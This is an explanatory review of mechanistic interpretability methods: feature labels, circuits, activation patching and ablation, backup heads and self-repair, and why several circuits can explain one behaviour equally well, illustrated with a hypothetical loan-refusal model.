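# Why labelled interpretability explanations can be wrong: coverage, label accuracy and redundant mechanisms

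## What a labelled explanation claims

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by studying the computation inside it. Engineers design the procedure that trains a language model, but they do not write the rules the trained model uses to reach its answers, and they almost never know those rules. Researchers have to work them out afterwards. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this as reverse engineering in three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, then test the proposal. The result is usually a labelled explanation, which is a diagram in which parts of the network have names such as "Texas" or "harmful request" and arrows run from part to part and finally to the output.

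### Parts, names and tests

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. Each layer of the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Most large language models are transformers, whose layers consist mainly of attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, and MLP blocks use neurons to process the information at a single position.

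Neurons would be the obvious things to put names on, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore look for features: directions or units in the activations that they take to stand for one thing, such as a topic or a plan. A popular tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. In the notation of Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, an encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list $z$ of feature strengths, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{h} = b + Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and $b$ is a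 fixed offset. Training minimises the average of

$$\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z),$$

which is the squared rebuilding error plus a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for using too many features at once. Meaning appears nowhere in the formula. A set of unreadable directions would score just as well, as Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out. Names come later, when a person or another language model looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and writes down what they have in common. Those words are the feature label.

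A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think are responsible for a given behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on one task. The nodes may be attention heads and MLP blocks, as in that paper, or features. An edge means that one node's output forms part of another's input. Researchers commonly judge a circuit by its faithfulness (how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the full model's behaviour) and its completeness (whether it includes every part that contributes).

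Some researchers start with a label and look for a part of the model that matches it. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to detect a property, using inputs already labelled as having or lacking it. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it, a distinction that Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*.

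Researchers test whether a component matters by changing its activation. Ablation removes the component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component's activation with its saved value. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence concerns. Setting the activation to zero would be a less specific test, because it would also remove any other information the component carries, such as the language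 of the sentence.

The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Noising puts corrupted values into a normal run to test whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising puts normal values into a corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy circuit in which an attention head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron combines the two words to produce "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising the head breaks the completion. Denoising the neuron restores it, but denoising only the head does not, because "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who relied on denoising single components would therefore leave the head out of the circuit.

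### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide loan applications, and the model refuses one. Researchers find a circuit that runs from features labelled "missed repayments" to the refusal. To test it, they run the model on the file of an applicant it had approved, but replace the circuit's activations with those from the refused file. The model now refuses this applicant too. The researchers report that the model refused the original loan because of missed repayments. But the model may also contain a route from the applicant's nationality to a refusal, and the researchers did not test for one.

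Their report sounds like a single statement. It contains four:

- the parts in the circuit contributed to this refusal;
- no other route through the model would have sufficed for it;
- the labels describe what the parts do;
- the examples that the researchers used to check the labels carried correct labels themselves.

Only an intervention can show that the parts contributed. Joshi and colleagues sort evidence by computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which runs from association (do A and B go together?) through intervention (does changing A change B?) to counterfactuals (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. A probe that reads "missed repayments" off the activations gives an association. The patching experiment is an intervention, and the researchers' sentence about this one applicant is, strictly,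 a counterfactual. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the case for a circuit is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to fresh examples. Even the patching result depends on what Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call pathway exclusivity, the assumption that the patch did not activate a route that was dormant in the normal run.

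It is much harder to establish that no other route exists, because that is a negative claim about the whole model. Even a clean result from the researchers' denoising test cannot support it, since the circuit and a parallel route active in the same run may each be sufficient for the refusal. Somebody who already suspects nationality can give the model a faultless file from an applicant of the same nationality and see whether it refuses. Without a specific suspicion, the natural test is to noise the circuit and see whether the refusal survives, though some models contain backup components that take over only when the usual ones fail.

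Papers seldom spell out what their explanations claim. Lin and Liu list "circuit completeness", the assumption that the targeted components account for all causal pathways, among the assumptions behind patching results. They audited ten well-known interpretability papers and found none with a section stating such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They acknowledge that one person coded the papers and that the sample was hand-picked, so the count is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence behind them. They attribute this to the unsettled vocabulary of a young field rather than to unreliable findings.

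Lamsiyah and colleagues offer a rough scale for how well a label is supported. A label that rests on a few selected examples has weak support. It has moderate support if it predicts when the feature will be active on unseen texts, both positive and negative. It has stronger support if its predictions also hold on hard negatives, which are texts that resemble positive examples but are not, and if it distinguishes the feature from its near neighbours. Hard negatives for "missed repayments" would include files that state "no missed repayments" and files that combine a foreign address with a perfect repayment record. If the feature turns out to be active on the foreign addresses, the circuit has been mislabelled and is itself the nationality route rather than a separate mechanism.

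These tests assume that somebody sorted the files correctly. Suppose the bank's database records a payment as missed whenever a transfer from abroad arrives a day late. A feature could match the database perfectly and pass every test on unseen files, yet still track something other than what its label describes. Behaviour labels, the verdicts that people attach to whole outputs or transcripts ("refused on credit grounds", "deceptive", "honest"), have the same weakness. Experiments on the model's internals do little to reveal these errors, because the evidence is in the payment ledgers and in the judgement of whoever marked the files.

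Suppose the bank's manager says the refusal was justified because the applicant had missed repayments. Even if we assume that missed repayments are a proper ground for refusal and nationality is not, the manager's claim depends on all four statements. If the circuit contributed nothing, the applicant did miss repayments, but this had no bearing on the outcome. If nationality alone would have been enough for a refusal, the applicant would have been refused even with a perfect repayment record. If the label is wrong, the refusal was based on something nobody has named. If the check files carried wrong labels, the manager has no good reason to trust the feature label, even if it happens to be right.

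An engineer who only wants to lower the bank's refusal rate needs less from an explanation, because it is enough to identify parts that have been shown to contribute to refusals. Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic school, represented by Neel Nanda and others, that judges interpretability by success on well-chosen proxy tasks and not by whether an explanation is uniquely correct. They object that this success carries over to new situations only if the proxy rules out other internal explanations that would pass now and fail later. Otherwise, adjusting the parts the engineer found may stop lowering the refusal rate when the bank's applicants change.

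### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, includes an explanation that the researchers tested by intervention. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or had simply memorised a similar sentence.

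They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, with 30 million features to replace the model's MLP neurons. They used it to draw an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others on this one prompt. They then pruned the graph, grouped related features and named the groups by hand. In the diagram, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", the word "capital" promotes "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote "say Austin".

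The diagram described the stand-in model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and made the model name other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The researchers then collected the "California" features from a parallel prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

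The swap is persuasive because the prediction follows from the labels, which Lindsey and colleagues fixed before measuring any effects. But the result would have been the same if the "Texas" group really represented "the answer will be Austin" and the "California" group "the answer will be Sacramento". Another of their results counts against that reading. Inhibiting the "capital" features left "Texas" largely unchanged, whereas a feature for the coming answer ought to depend on the question. This evidence is weaker than it looks because their intervention method automatically produces some effects of one feature on another. For that reason, they put most weight on changes in the model's output.

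There is good evidence that the labelled features contribute to the answer, and fairly good evidence that their labels are accurate. The correctness of the examples is easy to check, because anyone can look up the capital of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues also report a second route, in which direct positive connections run from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. They describe the two-step reasoning as coexisting with this shortcut, and they found parallel mechanisms of this kind in almost every prompt they studied. Neither the connections alone nor the swap, in which the experimenters chose how strongly to inject "California", can establish whether the shortcut would have produced "Austin" by itself.

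*ADAG* (2026), which presents a method for describing such graphs automatically, tests the same question on the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Steering (pushing a group of features up or down) had uneven effects. Steering the group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the most probable answer, at 93.4%. Steering "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" the most probable at 52.7%, followed by "Oklahoma" at 22.1%. That could mean that another mechanism also supported the answer, or just that the push was too weak. Steering "western state capitals" left "Austin" at 96.5%. The graph contained many such groups, whose labels about other states sounded relevant although the groups hardly influenced the output.

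Šekrst and Geld take the Dallas experiment as the best available standard for checking an explanation, but with the reservation that the features belong to the transcoder and not to Claude. Because the original model also produced "Sacramento", the experiment would probably have revealed a badly misleading transcoder, but they think this reduces the problem without removing it. The case was also selected, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published successes.

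To run the same experiment on the bank's model, researchers would suppress "missed repayments", activate features from an applicant with a spotless record, and check for an approval. An approval would be good evidence that the circuit mattered. A second refusal would be harder to interpret, because the label might be wrong, the edit might be too weak, or the applicant's nationality alone might have been enough to cause the refusal.

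## How redundant routes escape ablation and patching

An experiment that changes one route at a time can miss a second route that would have been enough for the same output, as nationality might have been for the refused loan. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model built from a single-layer transformer. Two attention heads, A and B, each output 1, and a simple function turns their sum $x$ into the model's output. If the function is $1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, either head is enough (A OR B). If it is $\max(0,\,x-1)$, both heads are needed (A AND B). In an additive version, B outputs 1.5 instead of 1, and the model's output is $x$ itself.

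| Intervention | A OR B | A AND B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal run) | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Remove A | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Remove B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both (corrupted run) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore only A in the corrupted run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Restore only B in the corrupted run | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

Removing one head at a time from the OR model makes both heads look unimportant, although removing both eliminates the output. Restoring one head at a time correctly identifies both heads in the OR model but misses both in the AND model. Both tests find both heads only in the additive model.

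"Remove B" and "restore only A" leave the model in the same state, with A on and B off, so the numbers in those two rows match. In noising, researchers compare that state with the normal run, where the OR model's output was also 1, so B seems to do nothing. In denoising, they compare it with the corrupted run, where the output was 0, so A seems to do everything.

Saturation in real networks has much the same effect as an OR gate. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two neurons that each push a third close to its maximum, so turning on the second adds almost nothing. When both are on, removing either one barely changes the third neuron.

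### One branch or none

Most automated methods for finding circuits rely on noising. Chen and colleagues argue that noising can recover all the branches of AND and additive combinations but not of OR combinations, while denoising can recover all the branches of OR and additive combinations but not of AND combinations. The number of OR branches a noising method finds depends on how it searches.

ACDC, a greedy method, tests connections one at a time and permanently deletes any whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. In the OR model, it might test A first, see no change and delete it. Removing B would then destroy the output, so B stays. If the search started with B, it would keep A instead. EdgePruning learns an on/off mask for every connection and is trained to keep few of them. It also keeps only one branch, because the second would add a connection without improving the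 result. The masks' starting values determine which branch it keeps. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection while all the others are intact, so it finds neither branch.

A circuit from ACDC or EdgePruning can therefore be perfectly faithful even if it omits half of every OR combination. The smallest faithful circuit contains only one branch of each combination, so optimising for faithfulness and small size favours circuits that leave out the other branches.

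Chen and colleagues propose running each method once with noising and once with denoising, then comparing the results. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND combinations, those that only denoising finds belong to OR combinations, and those that both find are additive. The two runs must produce circuits of about equal size, because otherwise the comparison misclassifies additive connections.

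Chen and colleagues tested the combined procedure on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, using three simple language tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing the combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, and the difference was largest with EAP. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. At 5,000 connections on one task, pairs of EdgePruning circuits from different random seeds differed in about 510 more connections under noising alone than under the combined procedure. The gap was 127 connections for ACDC and about 15 for EAP. Some of the improvement for EdgePruning may come from averaging, since its combined procedure takes the mean of two masks. Faithfulness hardly changed except with EAP, and the researchers concede that this makes it hard to show that the complete circuits are better. They regard their contribution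 as mainly theoretical.

On one of these tasks, nearly all the OR combinations joined heads with the same function, whereas AND combinations joined heads with different functions. If that held generally, a missed branch would usually duplicate something already in the diagram, and the explanation would still give the right reason. Missed repayments and nationality would be two different reasons, and one task in one small model is little evidence of how often such pairs occur. Mueller gives a hypothetical example in which one neuron detects geography terms, another detects political terms, and both promote the names of countries. The two would look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, and only more varied inputs would reveal the difference.

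### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers of causation have long known about this problem. On David Lewis's counterfactual account, an event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without it. Mueller takes a standard counterexample, a case of overdetermination, from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so by this test neither rock broke it. In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later if hers had not.

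A parallel route overdetermines an output as Billy's rock does in the first story, and a backup route acts like his rock in the second. McGrath and his colleagues, whose experiments are described below, give a small formula for the backup case. The output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the main component's contribution, normally equal to $u$, and $f$ is the backup's contribution. The backup $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and becomes $u$ otherwise, so setting $x$ to zero still gives an output of $u$.

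An explanation of a particular output can omit a dormant backup and still correctly describe how the model produced that output, because the backup did not contribute to it. The explanation will be wrong only about what would have happened if the main route had failed. If it omits a parallel route that did contribute, it will be wrong both about that and about how the output was produced.

In cases of preemption, simple ablations discover the main route only if the backup compensates imperfectly. Mueller says they miss only the backup, but if the backup fully restores the output, removing the main route changes nothing, so they miss the actual cause as well. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011), which presents a small programming language for causal diagrams, contains an example. A unit called Gen makes a unit called Pvt fire, but switching Gen off has no effect because a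 third unit, Maj, makes Pvt fire anyway.

Removing two routes together destroys the output whether they run in parallel or one is a backup for the other, so joint ablation cannot distinguish these cases. Denoising can, because copying a parallel route's normal activation into a corrupted run restores the output, whereas a fully dormant backup has no useful activation to copy. The combined procedure of Chen and colleagues would therefore miss such a backup. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They construct a model in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation and gradient, and removing either one alone has no effect, so no score that uses only this information from the intact model can tell them apart.

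Effects in neural networks are a matter of degree, so a redundant component may still have a small effect. However, Mueller points out that researchers usually keep only the components whose effects exceed some threshold, which would exclude it. Missing a few components at random would be an acceptable tradeoff for a tractable search, but a model may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the search will then miss the same kinds every time.

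### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers found the best-known backups by accident. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". This task, indirect object identification, has since become a standard test for circuit methods. The researchers measured the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" as a difference in logits, the scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Three attention heads, which they called name movers, copied the right name to the output.

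To check that they had not overlooked any copies of the name movers, the researchers knocked out all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now writing the name, and the researchers labelled the eight with the most direct influence "backup name movers". Before the knockout, four of these heads had closely resembled the name movers, two had attended equally to both names, and two had mostly copied the wrong one.

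Wang and colleagues responded with a formal test of completeness. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the full model and $C$ the circuit. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small, meaning that the circuit and the model should react alike when both lose the same parts. If a model contains two parallel circuits and $C$ is only one of them, removing all of $C$ leaves nothing on the left while the model on the right carries on working. Their own circuit, with the backups included, did well when they removed parts at random or one class of heads at a time. A greedy search for the worst subsets, however, found gaps of up to 3.09, against a normal logit difference of 3.56. Most of those subsets mixed heads of several kinds and had no obvious interpretation.

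They guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages robustness. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for this behaviour.

McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a certain player was known for, to compare two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's answer when everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how far that logit moves when the researcher ablates the layer and lets all later layers change in response. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected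 it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer should also damage whatever depends on it.

When one attention layer was ablated, later layers compensated in two ways. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, which is called the Hydra effect after the monster that regrows its heads. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where both reactions were strongest, they together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in how the rest of the network changed. The repair was incomplete on average, so ablation was still of some use as a test.

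### What the compensation figure measures

Those experiments removed whole layers on a single kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of training data for the open model Pythia-1B. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

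where the first term is the change in the correct token's logit and the second is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the ablation lowers a head's direct effect by 2.0 logits but the model's output falls by only 0.5. The self-repair is $-0.5-(-2.0)=1.5$, so something later in the model made up for three quarters of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many late-layer heads, across several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and very uneven. The same head could be well compensated on one token and hardly at all on the next, and occasionally the model did better without it. They still think self-repair is a manageable problem for circuit research, because a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate of an important component's effect will seldom exclude it from the circuit. They make exceptions for borderline components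 and for narrow sets of prompts, such as those most circuit studies use, where compensation may be complete.

Either of two mechanisms could account for the 1.5. A backup may have risen from 0 to 1.5 when the head was ablated. Or a later component may have been subtracting 1.5 in response to the head's output, and stopped when that output was removed. In that case the head's real contribution to the output was always 0.5, and no other component replaced it. Rushing and Nanda call this second mechanism anti-erasure and found it in small groups of neurons that changed from prompt to prompt. In the open model Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

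The label "backup" also depends on the task. On more general text, Rushing and Nanda observed GPT-2's backup name movers moving names even when nothing was ablated. They speculate that several heads can do the same job, and that the earliest one to do it signals to the others that it is done.

### Is the compensation an artefact?

Ablation can silence one attention head and leave the rest of the model as it was, which no ordinary input would do. Rushing and Nanda showed that part of the compensation is a by-product of this artificial intervention.

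Every component of a transformer adds its output to a running sum. Before the model reads its logits from that sum, a step called layer normalisation divides it by a scale factor that grows with the sum's overall size. Removing a head tends to shrink the sum, so the model divides by less, and everything that remains becomes slightly larger. For a head with nothing after it except this step, the change in the correct logit is

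$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the scale factors before and after the ablation. Take a logit of 15, a head with a direct effect of 0.5, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second takes away 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The formula for self-repair then reports 0.29 logits of compensation, more than half the head's direct effect, although no other component has reacted.

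Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30%, but they warn against treating this figure as precise. They describe it in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair, which are different quantities. Either way, much of the compensation remains unexplained. They advise researchers to hold the scale factor fixed during ablations and to avoid setting activations to zero, which disturbs the scale factor the most.

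When Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed in GPT-2 small, the documented backup heads kept about 80% of the importance they had gained when the name movers were removed. The gains of other heads shrank, so the backups stood out more clearly. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation. Their figure may be lower because they replaced the activation of only one or two neurons with values from a closely matched sentence, which need not shrink the sum being normalised.

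Ahmad and colleagues, who raise a different concern about artefacts, asked four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral) whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half the total effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these core neurons along a scale $\lambda$, where $+1$ is the neuron's normal value, $-1$ is its value on the matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is the midpoint.

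Ordinary ablations correspond to arbitrary values of $\lambda$. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so the midpoint is 2. Setting the activation to zero corresponds to $\lambda=-2$, which reverses the signal and doubles it. If a researcher believed this had removed the signal, some of the "compensation" in the results would actually be a reaction to the reversed and doubled signal.

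The scale also gives a way to test for backups. A component that switches on only when the main signal is lost should stay flat at first and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues found straight lines. A component's contribution $E$ to the verdict followed

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the core and $\gamma$ is a fixed slope. Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and for 52 of these it was negative, so that they supported the verdict less the stronger the core's signal was. The researchers call these 52 counterweights. Lines that they had fitted to three values of $\lambda$ predicted the results at intermediate values fairly well ($R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). On this account the downstream components do in the ablated model exactly what they do in the normal one, and what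 looks like repair is a counterweight easing off.

If that is right, many "backups" were already influencing the original output and belong in its explanation. GPT-2's backup name movers seem to be an example. In experiments by Gong and colleagues, they contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before anything was removed and 1.68 afterwards. Ahmad and colleagues could apply their method to ten heads in that circuit. Seven followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights.

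Ahmad and colleagues go further and claim that self-repair has a single explanation. Their evidence for this is weaker, because it comes mostly from one true-or-false task and from components they selected for promoting or suppressing words related to truth and falsehood. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a more complicated result in Pythia-410M. As the experimenters removed ten retrieval heads one by one, heads that suppress copying gradually stopped doing so, much as Ahmad and colleagues would predict, but a separate group of backup heads also contributed more and more. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not produce the same response, so the trigger must reach the backup heads indirectly.

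### Removing the known route and looking again

If the second route appears only when the first is gone, researchers can remove the first and repeat the search. Gong and colleagues do this with conditional co-ablation. They measure how much ablating each component changes the output, both in the intact model and after removing a known set of primary components, and rank the components by how much this effect increases.

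On GPT-2 small, the primary set was the three name movers. Removing them lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The method ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads, matched for damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the name movers. To check that the backups compensated for that loss, the researchers removed the name movers while holding the eight documented backups at their normal outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

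The results are weaker outside this much-studied circuit. The ranking agreed with independently measured repair in eleven of twelve tests across four mechanisms, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight other models, the components that the method selected completed the circuit better than random ones, but in only five did they do better than the next-strongest heads of the same type, an obvious alternative.

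The method also needs a first route to remove. When two parallel routes each suffice, ablating single components may reveal neither, and searching through combinations quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but these form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Denoising can often find a first route because it detects each parallel route separately. The researcher can then remove routes one at a time until the output fails, though the failure may be due to general damage to the model rather than the loss of the last route.

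## Several circuits that explain one behaviour equally well

Suppose two teams study the bank's refusal separately and find different circuits that each reproduce the decision. Neither team may have made a mistake, because the usual tests can accept both circuits. In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to interpretability methods, calling a method identifiable if only one explanation can meet its criteria. The paper counts two explanations as conflicting if they address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

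### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and test each one. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler gates compute XOR. One is (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), and another is (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A). The researchers counted 56 formulas that a network of this depth could implement.

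Of all the possible subnetworks, or circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly with everything else deleted. The next step was to read each remaining neuron as a logic gate, which requires choosing a cutoff above which its activation counts as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both its inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if the cutoff is 0.3 and an AND gate if it is 0.7. Either reading is acceptable as long as the later neurons can be read consistently with it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations of one tiny network.

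The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for a place in the network where it might run. To test a placement, researchers replace an intermediate value in the algorithm with its value on another input, make the matching swap inside the network, and check that the algorithm and the network still give the same output. Exchanging "Texas" for "California" in the Dallas experiment was an informal test of this kind. Méloux and colleagues tried only two XOR algorithms and found 159 placements that passed every such test, with some for each algorithm.

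The researchers repeated the exercise with other gates and wider layers. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. The circuit-first counts are too low because the researchers examined only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

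These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as separate circuits. But the two XOR formulas above are different algorithms, and choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

It is less clear whether the problem gets worse in large models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network of fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. They had expected that training a network on more tasks would make it use its parts more efficiently. A language model learns many tasks, so it may have less spare capacity than its size suggests. But they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They accept that results from toy networks may not carry over to language models,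 but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

### Two circuits with 96 connections in common

If researchers find many circuits for one task in a language model, the model may contain several mechanisms that could each produce the answer, like the two rocks thrown at the bottle. Or it may contain one mechanism, and the circuits may be partial descriptions of it that all pass the tests. The difference matters to the bank because a diagram that omits a second mechanism may omit a reason for the refusal, whereas a partial diagram of a single mechanism may omit only detail.

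Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that one behaviour can have several mechanisms. They searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete the Mary-and-John sentences and still work when every connection outside the circuit is set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. On eight other standard tasks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%. When the researchers ran the search twenty times on the Mary-and-John task, only 11 of the 7,382 connections found in at least one circuit were in all twenty.

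Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that these circuits coexist and are active in normal operation, unlike backups, which become active only after a failure. Their removal experiment does not settle this. Deleting the first circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to 46%, slightly below guessing, although it removed only 96 of the second circuit's connections. If the second circuit were independent, it should have kept performing the task. However, the search also favoured circuits whose removal broke the task, so the first circuit may include a few connections that the second needs. Deleting only the connections unique to the first circuit would be a better test.

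A circuit that works in isolation may also play a different role in the full model. The smallest circuit the researchers found was a chain of three connections, running from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output. Alone, it chose the right name 86.7% of the time. In the full model, cutting any one of the three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. Since one cut already breaks the chain, the extra damage from the second must come from something else these connections do in the full model.

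Their theoretical explanation is that each connection adds a small contribution to the final logits, and the task only requires the right name to have a higher logit than the wrong one. There are thousands of these contributions, so many different subsets are enough to meet that requirement. This would produce circuits with little in common even if the model had a single mechanism spread across many connections.

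If so, a more demanding test should accept fewer circuits, and some evidence suggests that it does. When Chen, Jin and colleagues used EdgePruning to find circuits that only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair shared 6% of their combined connections. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair shared 34%. The kind of ablation also matters. When the researchers ran ACDC with the attention heads in different orders and replaced deleted activations with values from corrupted inputs, the resulting circuits had 174 connections in common out of 608. When they used zeros instead, the circuits had 302 in common out of 6,951.

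### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Two circuits that look different may still compute the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and must continue with D. The letters stand for words, which can be changed without changing the task. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training text, matched the bands for word length, and added a fifth set that mixed words from all four. They then ran ACDC on three samples from each of these five sets in five open Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

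In the largest model, two circuits from the same word-frequency band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. The gap was small but statistically reliable, and the other four models had similar gaps. Someone who compared only the diagrams might have concluded from this that rare and common words have their own copying circuits.

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions, added the connections found for only one band, and measured accuracy on every band. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others, while the same number of random connections raised it by 1. So the connections found only for rare words were almost as useful for common ones. The band-specific connections were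 also unstable, with only about 1% appearing in all three runs. In a separate test without the circuits, the researchers swapped activations between sequences from different bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two sequences came from the same band.

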